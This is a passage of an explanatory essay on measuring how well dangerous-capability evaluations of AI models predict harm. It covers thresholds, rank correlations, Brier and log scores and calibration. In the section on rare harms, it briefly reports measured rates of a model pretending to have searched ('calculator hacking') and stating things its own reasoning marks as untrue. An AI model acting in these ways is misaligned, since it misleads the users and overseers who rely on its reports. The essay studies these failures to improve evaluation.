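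F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

For Finley's tornadoes, π is about 0.018, and always forecasting a tornado gives an F1 of only 0.04, compared with 0.37 for Finley's forecasts. Always answering "unsafe" gives 0.67 on a test set in which half the cases are unsafe, and 0.89 if 80% are. An F1 of 0.8 could therefore be a good result or worse than no test at all, depending on the base rate. With the line at 0.04, R in effect answers "unsafe" every time. Its F1 is 0.29, as the formula gives for one incident in six models, while S gets 0.40.

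F1 also counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Someone who believes a miss is 24 times worse should add up the errors with that weighting instead of using F1.

### Near misses and wild misses

A threshold does not measure how far wrong an evaluation was. R gave model D a .80 chance of a serious incident and S gave it .05, but with the threshold at .04 both count equally as false alarms. If S had given D .039, about one percentage point lower, D would have been a correct pass and S's total penalty would have fallen by a third. Similarly, a probability of .039 for model A would have counted as the same miss as .001.

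One reply is that only the decision matters. A company that left A without safeguards would suffer the same incident whether its evaluators had put the risk at 3.9% or 0.1%. This reply seems right to me as a way of counting past losses, if the evaluation is used only to decide whether to add a fixed set of safeguards and everyone agrees on the danger threshold.

Judging by a danger threshold works less well for choosing who should evaluate the next model. The evaluator who said 3.9% would need only a small correction to catch a similar model next time, while the one who said 0.1% may have misunderstood the danger entirely. Companies' decisions also have more than two outcomes. OpenAI tightened security around Astra while it was still unsure whether the model was Critical, so an evaluation that put Astra just under the Critical threshold would have led to more protection than one that put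 it far below. Scoring the evaluation against both the threshold for precautions and the threshold for a Critical finding would capture that difference. When nobody knows which threshold will matter, the score can be averaged over many.

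## The case for judging it by the order of all models

An evaluation that ranks every model correctly can be used with any danger threshold, because the models above the threshold are always at the top of the list. Someone only has to decide how far down the list the threshold falls. The ranking also helps people who have no threshold in mind, such as a hospital choosing among six models.

The main argument for judging an evaluation by the order of all models is that when researchers change a test, models' scores often change a lot while their order changes much less. If dangerous capability evaluations behave similarly, the order is the part of the result most likely to hold outside the laboratory.

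### What survived on ImageNet

The best-known evidence comes from image recognition. Researchers competed on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, for most of the 2010s, and may have fitted their models to its particular test pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' order hardly changed. ResNet-152 ranked 21st and the much older AlexNet 64th on both tests.

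A fixed pass mark would have held up far worse than the ranking. At least 30 models scored above 75% on the old photographs, but the best score on the new ones was 72.2%.

First place was less stable than the order as a whole. The model that had led on the old test dropped to third and the fourth-place model took the lead, though only 0.4 points had separated them. An evaluator judged by its top pick would have failed because of that near-tie, while one judged by the full ranking would have scored only slightly lower.

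Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tried a much bigger change in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset the size of ImageNet from uncurated web images, with 1,000 categories that ImageNet lacks and no human labelling, and trained nine well-known model designs on it from scratch. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets.

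Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the Ladder paper and wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), concludes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that scores don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but rankings do to a surprising degree. He therefore calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

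That claim is about comparing methods, and Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending it to benchmarks used to measure how capable a model is, which include dangerous capability evaluations. Their experiment also compared one image test with another. Safeguards, users and defenders all affect whether a model that passes a hacking test could help with a real break-in, so models could keep the same order across many new tests and still rank differently in real use.

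### Scoring an order

Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau are the usual measures of how well two rankings agree. Both run from −1 for a complete reversal to +1 for a perfect match, and average zero for random rankings.

Spearman's rho starts from the difference d between each model's place in the evaluation and its true place. For n models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

In the six-model example, P's places are out by 0, 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4. The squares add up to 40, so rho is 1 − 240/210, or −0.14. Q's places are out by 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so its rho is 0.83.

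Kendall's tau looks at pairs of models instead:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Six models make 15 pairs. P correctly orders the five pairs that include A but reverses the other ten, for a tau of −0.33. Q reverses only two, A with B and A with C, for a tau of 0.73. By either measure, P does worse than a random shuffle would on average, even though it identified the worst model.

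Kendall's tau counts every pair of models ranked in the wrong order equally, while Spearman's rho weights each such pair by how many places apart the two models are in the true order. If the true order runs from A to F, ranking A below F counts five times as much under rho as ranking A below B.

Neither measure depends on where in the list a swap falls. Swapping A and B lowers tau to 0.87 and rho to 0.94, and so does swapping E and F, although A and B are 28 harms per million sessions apart and E and F only one. Top-weighted measures such as average-precision correlation account for the position of a swap but not the size of the gap. If each pair in Kendall's tau is weighted by its gap in harm, P scores 0.51 and Q scores 0.48. Q's large lead in unweighted tau came from counting P's ten fairly minor mistakes as five times as bad as Q's two large ones.

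However, there is a good reason to ignore the gaps between an evaluation's scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses Spearman's rho to compare benchmarks because progress on them is uneven and scores bunch together as models approach the maximum. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, so it would be lower for two benchmarks whose scores bunch in different places. *FVH-Bench* (2026) explains that Spearman's rho is the same calculation applied to ranks instead of scores, with tied models sharing the average of their ranks. Evaluations R and S both have a rho of 1 with the harm rates. R's Pearson correlation is 0.83 and S's is almost 1.00, and R's is lower only because its probabilities are evenly spaced.

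Epoch AI found a median correlation (rho) of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that the figure depends heavily on which models are compared. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order. A dangerous capability evaluation that ranks models well over several years should therefore also have to rank them better than simply ordering them by release date would.

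### Rankings of language models

Hardt doubts that language models' rankings are as stable as those on ImageNet. Developers train on different and often secret data, so one model's training may have prepared it for a test more than another's. Rankings that combine many tests can also change with the set of models included. Adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the top models.

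Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried to remove the difference in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (ICLR 2026). They first ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks in the usual way. The average tau between two benchmarks was only 0.52, and even two tests of the same skill often disagreed. After they trained every model on the same practice material for each benchmark, the average tau rose to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 88% of pairs of models on average, up from 76%.

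For dangerous capabilities, the equivalent would be to give every model the same tools and the same amount of the testers' time. The better tools that sharply raised GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score could also have changed its rank if testers hadn't given them to the other models.

But training before testing measures how a model could perform after further training, not how it performs now. This suits open-weight models, which attackers can retrain, better than models that people can use only as the developer supplies them. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* acknowledges in its ICLR abstract that testing models as they are remains useful for judging "deployment-ready performance". The largest models in the experiment had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that worry regulators, and some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models.

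More recent evidence covers small and large changes to a test separately. In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Paul reports a tau above 0.9 across 264,761 rewordings of the questions. Moving from one software benchmark to its harder successor cut the score from 93.9% to 77.8% but preserved the ranking. On a series of abstract puzzles, the score fell from 84.6% to 0.37%, which is so close to zero that it leaves almost no room to rank models.

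The order of models in safety tests can also stay mostly the same when their scores change. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had an AI judge mark them under 12 different wordings of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers marked as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. A danger threshold of 20% would have flagged no models under some wordings and three under others. But the average tau between wordings was 0.89, which means that, on average, fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models swapped order.

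The order of models doesn't always stay the same when the task changes. *SHELF* (2026) ranked 24 models that turn text into numbers for searching, and found similar orders on artificial library records and on two real collections. But *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that language models typically moved six or seven places between commonsense tests and practical tasks. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), the order of six models was fairly stable across languages for grammar, but for coherence, five of the 15 pairs of models swapped order between Estonian and English. Going from a capability test to real incidents is probably more like these last two changes than like rewording a test.

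Even on one test, the order means little when models are close. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that only 3.6 points separated the top ten AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and none of the 45 pairs differed significantly. When they checked the repairs more strictly on a longer list of 30, 8 of the 18 pairs of adjacent agents with different scores swapped places. Deleting the same share of successes at random, instead of by stricter checks, swapped about as many pairs.

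Dong and colleagues recommend grouping such models into tiers, and *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public services, gives similar advice. Dong and colleagues also trace part of the problem to pass-or-fail marking. In one set of programming contests, the top ten models formed three distinct tiers by contest score, but only one when a run passed by matching the median human. AISI's Zero Energy range also can't rank GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, because both have a 100% success rate.

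### When the outcome is yes or no

To calculate rho or tau, someone needs to know each model's true place. Often the only record is that some models had a serious incident and others didn't. The usual ranking measure in that case is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen model with an incident was scored riskier than a randomly chosen model without one. It considers only pairs made up of one model of each kind, and a tied score counts as half right:

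AUC = (right + ½ tied) / all such pairs

Somers' D applies Kendall's approach to the same pairs:

D = (right − wrong) / all such pairs

Doubling the AUC and subtracting 1 gives (2 × right + tied − all) / all. Since every pair is right, wrong or tied, this simplifies to (right − wrong) / all, which is Somers' D. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and therefore a Somers' D of zero.

If A's incident is the only outcome on record, there are five pairs to consider, A with each of the other models. P orders all five correctly, for an AUC of 1.0. Q orders three correctly, for an AUC of 0.6 and a Somers' D of 0.2. P now scores higher than Q, the reverse of the result under rho and tau, although the evaluations and the harm are the same.

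The result depends on how much harm counts as a serious incident. Suppose a model counts as having had one if its harm rate exceeds a certain level. Lowering that level adds model B, then model C, and so on.

| Models with an incident | AUC of P | AUC of Q |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| A, B | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| A, B, C | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.20 | 1.00 |

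P wins only if the line falls between B's 12 harms per million sessions and A's 40.

If we convert each AUC in a column to Somers' D and average the five, weighting each by its number of pairs, we get exactly Spearman's rho, which is −0.14 for P and 0.83 for Q. The same is true for any two orders without ties. Rho therefore suits someone who doesn't know where the line for serious harm will fall and wants to allow for all the possibilities. For someone who does know, the AUC for that line is a better ranking measure, but they may not want a ranking measure at all, because AUC doesn't reflect how serious misses and false alarms are.

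### A compass or a certificate

R and S rank the six models identically, so they get the same rho, tau and AUC, however different their probabilities are. A perfect ranking is possible whether all six models are safe, all are dangerous, or only some are dangerous.

Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist, thinks much of the argument about benchmarks comes from confusing two uses of them. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo compares a benchmark that guides comparison to a compass, which has to point in the right direction. A benchmark that shows a system is ready for use is a certificate, and its absolute score has to mean something. Recht and colleagues' result supports the first use and undermines the second. Koyejo says the result proves that rankings can be robust but doesn't guarantee that they will be, because training aimed at the test, cheating and saturated scores can all change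 the order.

Koyejo argues that regulators need certificates more than companies do. A company that distrusts a benchmark can run a small trial before committing itself, but regulators usually can't. They either act after the harm, through recalls and liability, or rely on standardised evidence collected before release. Developers will also optimise for whatever bar a regulator writes into the rules. If a developer misreads a benchmark during training, it wastes its own time, but if an unready system passes a regulator's bar, the harm falls on people who had no part in the measurement.

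This seems right for deciding whether to allow a release, but it is less convincing for setting priorities, such as which models to inspect first, where an accurate order is enough.

A regulator needs to rank models by harm, but most safety benchmarks measure something else. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates, which ignore how often people make each kind of request. They suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use.

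The paper's figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, show how the frequency of requests can change an order. Haiku refused 80.6% of requests involving violence or extremism and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so it looks weaker on violence. But sexual requests made up 5.9% of real messages, compared with 0.8% for violence. By the paper's formula, about 9.0 messages per thousand would be sexual requests that Haiku didn't refuse, compared with 1.5 for violence. (The paper's table gives different products for these two categories, which don't follow from its formula.) Models with different groups of users could change places in a ranking in the same way.

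### How much six models can show

A rank correlation from a handful of models is very uncertain. A standard approximation for the 95% interval around Spearman's rho is

tanh[ artanh(ρ) ± 1.96 √(1.06 / (n − 3)) ]

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent and artanh is its inverse. For Q's rho of 0.83 on six models, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.98. The approximation is crude with so few models, but it gives an idea of the scale. P's interval runs from −0.86 to 0.77, so the two overlap for most of their length. With 20 models, a rho of 0.83 would have an interval of about 0.60 to 0.93.

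A rank correlation (rho) across only a few models can be unreliable. *RSI Arena* (2026) compares ten models and treats any rho between −0.65 and 0.65 as possibly due to chance. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) describes two safety benchmarks that seemed to rank seven models in roughly opposite orders, with a rho of −0.64, but the rho across 18 models was +0.02. Removing a single model can also erase or reverse a correlation, as *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found in one of its tests.

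A supporter of full rankings can reply that the alternatives are even more uncertain. A top pick gives only one right-or-wrong result, while the full order uses all 15 pairs of models. Of the 720 possible orders of six models, only 20 have two or fewer swapped pairs, so random guessing would match or beat Q's tau less than 3% of the time.

The advantage grows over several panels. Suppose each extra swapped pair makes an evaluator about half as likely to produce an order. That evaluator would name the riskiest model about half the time, like the good evaluation that took 12 panels to recognise by its top picks. Counting swapped pairs would take only three panels to recognise it. If passing meant swapping at most 14 of the 45 pairs across those panels, the evaluator would pass about 87% of the time and a guesser about 4%.

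This is a strong argument for the full ranking when mistakes are spread evenly through the list. An evaluator like P, who always finds the worst model and reverses the rest, would fail no matter how many panels there were. The calculation also assumes that the panels are independent and that someone knows the true order of harm for all six models. If we know only that one of them had an incident, the AUC depends only on where the evaluator placed that model, and a guesser has a one in six chance of a perfect score, the same as when only the top pick is scored.

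## The case for judging it by stated probabilities

R and S put the six models in the same order, so any measure of order gives them the same score, but an insurer would notice the difference in their probabilities. The sum of an evaluation's probabilities is the number of serious incidents to expect. This was 4.95 for R and 1.00 for S, and there was one incident.

Probabilities also contain all the information required to apply the other yardsticks. A reader can use S's figures to name the riskiest model, rank the other five and see which ones lie past any danger threshold. The figures also show how far apart the models are, with A three times as likely as B to have a serious incident and 30 times as likely as F. A reader can't recover the probabilities from a top pick, a list of flagged models or a ranking.

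Outsiders can also check stated probabilities. An evaluator who calls a model "high risk" can claim to have been right whatever happens. But if an evaluator gives each of 20 models a 90% chance of an incident and only three have one, those estimates were probably far too high.

### Predicting results before seeing them

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (April 2024), Alan Chan proposed grading AI developers on how well they predict their own models' behaviour. Chan notes that an earlier blog post had briefly discussed the idea. In Chan's main example, a developer needs a licence to release a model and submits its test results to a regulator. The regulator writes a second set of tests, covering the same kind of task with more varied inputs, and describes them to the developer. The developer predicts whether the model will pass each test without running it, and the regulator compares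 the predictions with the results.

A developer that does little better than chance probably doesn't understand how its results carry over to new situations. The regulator could then ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

Further tests can supply hundreds of outcomes as soon as someone runs them. Chan reasons that a developer who can't predict their results probably can't predict real use either. But predicting the tests correctly doesn't show that the developer can predict real use, because real users may do things that neither the original tests nor the further ones cover.

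Chan's example uses yes-or-no answers, which don't show how sure the developer was. It also treats about 50% accuracy as chance, although always giving the more common answer can score much higher, as it did with Finley's tornado forecasts. Elsewhere in the proposal, Chan suggests a better standard, which is that the developer should beat a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it.

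Chan also cautions that a developer could run the extra tests and skip the predictions, and that if everyone predicts about equally badly, a poor grade is weak evidence about any one developer.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cite Chan's proposal in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and apply it to real use. Working at OpenAI, they predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways in ChatGPT, then measured how often it did.

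### Two penalties for a wrong probability

Marking probabilities takes a rule that forecasters can't exploit. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that forecasters were studying the scoring system instead of the weather, and were forecasting something other than what they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score to remove the temptation. If an evaluator gives a model probability q of an incident, the penalty is

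(1 − q)² if there is an incident, and q² if there isn't

The Brier score is the average penalty over all the models, so lower is better. (Brier's own version also added the squared error for "no incident", which doubles every score.)

To see why honesty pays, suppose that the true probability is p. The expected penalty for stating q is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

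The evaluator cannot change p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty.

Some reasonable-looking scoring rules give evaluators a reason to misstate their beliefs. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, an evaluator who believed the probability was p and stated q would expect a penalty of p + q(1 − 2p). For any p below one half, that is lowest at q = 0, so an evaluator who believed that a model had a 20% chance of an incident would do best to state 0%.

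Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. So is the log score, which they trace back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. Good, in *Rational Decisions*, a lecture from 1951 that appeared in print the next year, suggested a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates. The log score's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

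−ln q if there is an incident, and −ln(1 − q) if there isn't

The slope of its expected value is (q − p)/[q(1 − q)], which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the minimum is again at q = p.

On the six invented models, the two scores come out as follows.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.538 | 1.41 |
| 50% for every model | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| One in six for every model | 0.139 | 0.45 |
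| S | 0.036 | 0.16 |

R ranks the models perfectly but scores worse than a forecaster who gives every model the same chance, whether that chance is one in six or one in two. S scores better than both. The one-in-six forecast relies on hindsight, since nobody knew in advance that exactly one model would have an incident. Brier recommended that a forecaster with no skill forecast the base rate, using the best estimate from past records.

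These numbers mean little without the base rate. If one model in fifty has an incident, forecasting 2% for every model takes no skill but gives a Brier score of 0.0196, which is lower than S's 0.036. Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced exactly the same cases.

A common way around this is a skill score, the share of the base-rate forecaster's penalty that an evaluator removes. S removes 74% of it. R's skill score is −2.87, because its penalty is nearly four times the base-rate forecaster's. But Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally not proper, even when they are built from a proper score. The advantage of stating probabilities that differ from one's beliefs shrinks as the number of cases grows, but it could matter with six models. It is safer to report the plain score beside the base-rate forecaster's.

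### Calibration and resolution

R separates the dangerous model from the others but puts all its probabilities too high. Brier's paper contains an early example of this fault in its list of 85 rain forecasts. It rained only half the time after forecasts of 80% or more, and 7% of the time after forecasts below 20%, so the forecasters could tell wet days from dry ones but gave the wrong percentages.

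The meteorologist Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of Finley's tornado forecasts, found a way to measure the two qualities separately. Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration penalty − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, sort the cases by the probability the evaluator gave. In group k, there are n_k cases with a stated probability of P_k, and incidents occurred in a share f_k of them. With N cases in all and a base rate of f,

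calibration penalty = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − P_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − f)²

uncertainty = f(1 − f)

The calibration penalty is zero if incidents happen as often as the evaluator said. Resolution is higher when incident rates differ more between the groups, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same cases.

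Suppose 10 of 100 models have an incident. Two evaluators pick the same 20 models as the riskier group, which includes eight of the 10 that have incidents. The first evaluator gives each model in that group a 50% chance of an incident and each of the others a 10% chance. The second gives them 90% and 70%. A third evaluator gives all 100 models a 10% chance.

| Forecast | Calibration penalty | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
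|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or 10% | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.090 | 0.074 |
| 90% or 70% | 0.415 | 0.023 | 0.090 | 0.482 |
| 10% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The third evaluator is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between models. The first two separated the models equally well, so both would score 0.0675 if someone replaced their probabilities with the incident rates of the two groups, 40% and 2.5%.

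Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses this replacement to explain the split more simply. The calibration penalty is how much correcting the probabilities improves the score, and resolution is how much better the corrected forecast scores than the base rate. These definitions also let us split other scores, including the log score.

According to Zhu and Ebert, who work on verifying weather forecasts, statistical correction can always repair calibration but can't improve resolution. That is a reason to tolerate poor calibration. But a regulator facing a new kind of danger has no past outcomes to base a correction on and has to use the probabilities as stated, so calibration matters more there.

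The split also needs plenty of cases in each group. Neither R nor S gives any two of the six invented models the same probability, so each group contains one model and its incident rate is either 0 or 1. Correcting the probabilities would then make either forecast perfect in hindsight. It would do the same for an evaluation that ranked the six models backwards, as long as it gave six different probabilities. Siegert describes two remedies, grouping similar probabilities or fitting a smooth curve through them.

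Even then, small samples make calibration hard to judge. An evaluator who gives 20 models a 5% chance each should expect one incident. If those probabilities are right and the incidents are independent, there is a 36% chance of seeing none and an 8% chance of seeing three or more.

A single score that covers both ranking and calibration is still useful. A rank measure such as AUC ignores calibration, and researchers who report a calibration error beside it have no principled way to weigh one against the other. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, compared models that predict breast cancer risk. One had the lowest AUC (0.574, compared with 0.606 for the best) but a marginally better log score (0.155 compared with 0.156, where lower is better). Its better calibration made up for its weaker ability to separate patients by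 risk.

Proper scoring rules are still unusual. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. Among the papers that evaluated yes-or-no predictions, fewer than 15% used proper scoring rules. At ICML, the largest of the three conferences, fewer than 5% of such papers used them, and more than half reported plain accuracy.

### From a test score to a probability

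Most dangerous capability evaluations don't state probabilities, and neither do P and Q, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them directly. Williams and colleagues observe that most pre-release tests also give little evidence of how often a model will misbehave once people use it, partly because testers choose unusually hard or hostile prompts.

The usual remedy is to look at what happened after similar scores in the past. Suppose every past panel had six models and one incident, and P's first-placed model had the incident in half of those panels. A reader could then give the first-placed model a 50% chance of an incident and each of the others 10%. P would get a Brier score of 0.05 on this panel and would average 0.117 over many panels, slightly better than the 0.139 from always giving each model a one-in-six chance.

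With numerical scores, someone can fit a line instead. Williams and colleagues did this for an existing OpenAI test made up of prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. For each kind of misbehaviour, they fitted

log(rate in use) = α × log(share of unsafe answers on the test) + β

to three earlier models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They then put GPT-5.4's test result into the formula to predict its rate in use.

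Some of the predictions were close. For graphic violence, the line predicted 12.1 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 13.7. Other predictions were far too low. On prompts about non-violent crime, the three earlier models had given unsafe answers between 7.7% and 16.3% of the time, but GPT-5.4 gave none. The line therefore had to be extended far beyond its data, and it predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the measured rate was 11.4. For extremism, all three earlier models had scored zero on the test, so there was no trend to fit. The prediction was 0.1, and the measured rate was 4.6.

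The line for sexual content slopes the wrong way. The earlier models that did better on the test had produced more of this content in use, so the fitted α is about −1. GPT-5.4 did worse on the test than GPT-5.2, so the line predicted that the rate would fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000, but it rose to 110.2. Three models are too few to show whether such a pattern is real.

If the test is a fair sample of real use, no line is needed, because the share of bad answers already estimates the rate. OpenAI's main forecasts for GPT-5.4 came from a test like this, in which the new model answered messages from real conversations with older models. This method works for faults that turn up in ordinary conversations. But a company could not use it to estimate how often its model will help someone build a biological weapon, because few if any of the sampled conversations would involve a serious attempt.

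Fitting a curve to past outcomes doesn't help if the incident has never happened. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no events, finds the curve that makes the recorded outcomes most likely. With no incidents on record, that curve puts every model's probability as close to zero as possible. Probabilities for the worst harms therefore have to come from someone's judgement, perhaps with the help of a model of the steps an attacker would need to take. A proper scoring rule can score these probabilities just as well, but only once there are outcomes to compare them with.

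### How little a rare harm counts

A more serious objection is that both scores are averages over cases, and a rare harm is absent from nearly all of them. An evaluator can therefore badly misjudge the probability of that harm and still score almost as well.

Using the log score, the expected extra penalty for stating q when the truth is p is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

For the Brier score it is (q − p)². The first two rows below use OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 and treat the measured rates as the true ones. The first is for "calculator hacking", in which the model does a sum with its web browser and acts as though it had searched for the answer. The second is for stating things as facts when the model's own reasoning indicates they aren't true. The third row is invented.

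| Stated | True | Wrong by a factor of | Extra log penalty per case | Extra Brier penalty per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 per 100,000 | 35.2 per 100,000 | 21 | 0.0007 | 0.0000001 |
| 127.2 per 100,000 | 322.3 per 100,000 | 2.5 | 0.0010 | 0.000004 |
| 2% | 1% | 2 | 0.0031 | 0.0001 |

Underestimating the probability of a rare harm by a factor of 21 is penalized less than a quarter as much as saying 2% instead of 1% under the log score, and about 900 times less under the Brier score. An evaluator with limited time would therefore improve their average score most by working on the common, mostly minor problems.

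The log score is a better choice here than the Brier score. Suppose one model in 100 has an incident. One evaluator gave every model a 0.01% chance, a hundred times too low, and another gave every model 5%, five times too high. The first evaluator gets the better Brier score (0.0100 against 0.0115, where lower is better), but the second gets the better log score (0.081 against 0.092). Flores and colleagues explain the difference by treating both scores as averages over possible danger thresholds, with the log score giving extra weight to the extreme ones, where one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. Bickel, who compared the two rules with a third, also favours the log score when the aim is to rank forecasters.

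The log score also has a problem with rare events. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an evaluator who gives an incident a probability of zero gets an unlimited penalty if it happens, and no record of good forecasts can make up for it. The Brier penalty for the same mistake is 1. Reporting a clean test result as 0% would be a mistake of arithmetic more than of judgement, because the result can't show that an incident is impossible, though some would say that an unlimited penalty is fair for claiming that it is.

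Williams and colleagues avoid it by smoothing. If a test finds K failures in N attempts, they use (K + ½)/(N + 1) as the forecast. No failures in 1,000 attempts gives a forecast of about 0.05%, and none in 12 gives 3.8%. When a harm never appears in testing, the forecast therefore depends only on the number of attempts. This is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but it doesn't show how the models differ.

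### Making rare harms count

One reply is to score the ratio instead of the difference. Williams and colleagues say they care less about absolute error than about large multiplicative misses, and for most of their analysis they divide the larger of the predicted and measured rates by the smaller. By this measure, the miss on calculator hacking counts as 21 and the invented forecast of 2% counts as 2, which is closer to how most people would judge them. But a ratio needs a measured rate, so it can't be used to score a forecast of whether a single model will have an incident. Williams and colleagues also found it awkward for statistical testing and used a log score for their formal comparisons. A ratio doesn't measure severity either. The worst miss in their study, for example, concerned a model that pretended to have looked something up.

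Weighting by severity deals with that, but there is a wrong way to do it. Chan notes that underestimating a dangerous model may be more costly than overestimating it, and that a regulator who penalises underestimates more heavily may teach developers to exaggerate. The size of the effect is easy to work out. If the Brier penalty counts w times as much whenever an incident happens, the expected penalty is lowest at

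q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w at 24, the penalty for a miss in the earlier example, an evaluator who believes the risk is 5% gets the best expected score by stating 56%. Chan suggests also marking the developer's reasoning, or penalising those who repeatedly overestimate.

A simpler solution is to weight each forecast by the kind of harm, before anyone knows the outcome. A forecast about biological weapons might count 1,000 times as much as one about calculator hacking, whether or not the harm occurs. Multiplying both possible penalties by the same number doesn't change which forecast is best, and a sum of proper scores is still proper, so forecasters still get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. With the log score, even a weight of five would be enough to make the 21-fold miss outweigh the forecast of 2%. People will disagree about the weights, but using an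 unweighted average is also a judgement about severity, because it treats all harms as equally bad.

Weighting penalties doesn't help if the harm never appears in the data. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and one evaluator states exactly that rate while another says one in a billion. A sample of a million conversations has a 90% chance of containing no such failure, in which case the second evaluator gets the better score. Multiplying both evaluators' penalties by 1,000 wouldn't change how often this happens. A proper score ensures only that the first evaluator would do better on average over many such samples, and nobody wants to wait for that many when the harm is catastrophic.

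Pooling forecasts helps because it adds outcomes. If an evaluator forecasts 100 different failures that each occur once in 10 million conversations, a million conversations should contain about ten of them. An evaluator who had put each at one in a billion would have expected 0.1, and would almost certainly score worse than one who had stated the correct probability.

The disadvantage of pooling harms is that errors can cancel out. OpenAI forecast the rates of nine kinds of deceptive or otherwise misaligned behaviour for GPT-5.4, including calculator hacking. The forecasts add up to 1,000 cases per 100,000 replies and the measured rates to 1,133, so the pooled forecast is only 12% too low, even though the forecast for one behaviour was off by a factor of 21. It makes more sense to pool only harms that are about equally serious and too rare to score separately, and to score the others one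 by one.

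## Whether the decision is known in advance

People who favour different ways of judging an evaluation often have different uses for it in mind. A regulator who enforces one legal threshold can judge an evaluation only at that threshold. An institute that publishes its results for insurers, companies and governments doesn't know which threshold, if any, each of them will use.

### Two evaluations that change places

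Whether the decision is known in advance hardly matters for choosing between R and S. Let c be the loss from a false alarm divided by the combined loss from a false alarm and a miss. By the earlier cost rule, c is also the probability above which flagging a model is the better choice. S does at least as well as R at any c outside the range .90 to .95. R is therefore better only for someone who thinks a false alarm is 9 to 19 times as bad as a miss, which would be an odd view of dangerous AI models.

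Two more invented evaluations, T and U, are harder to choose between. Both cover the same 100 models, 10 of which have a serious incident. T gives 20 models a 40% chance of an incident and the other 80 a 2.5% chance. U gives five models an 80% chance and the other 95 about 6.3%. Eight of T's 20 riskier models and four of U's five have incidents, so both evaluations are perfectly calibrated.

| | T | U |
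|---|---|---|
| Cost if a miss is as bad as a false alarm | 10 | 7 |
| Cost if a miss is 24 times as bad | 60 | 90 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0675 | 0.0642 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.228 | 0.249 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.69 |

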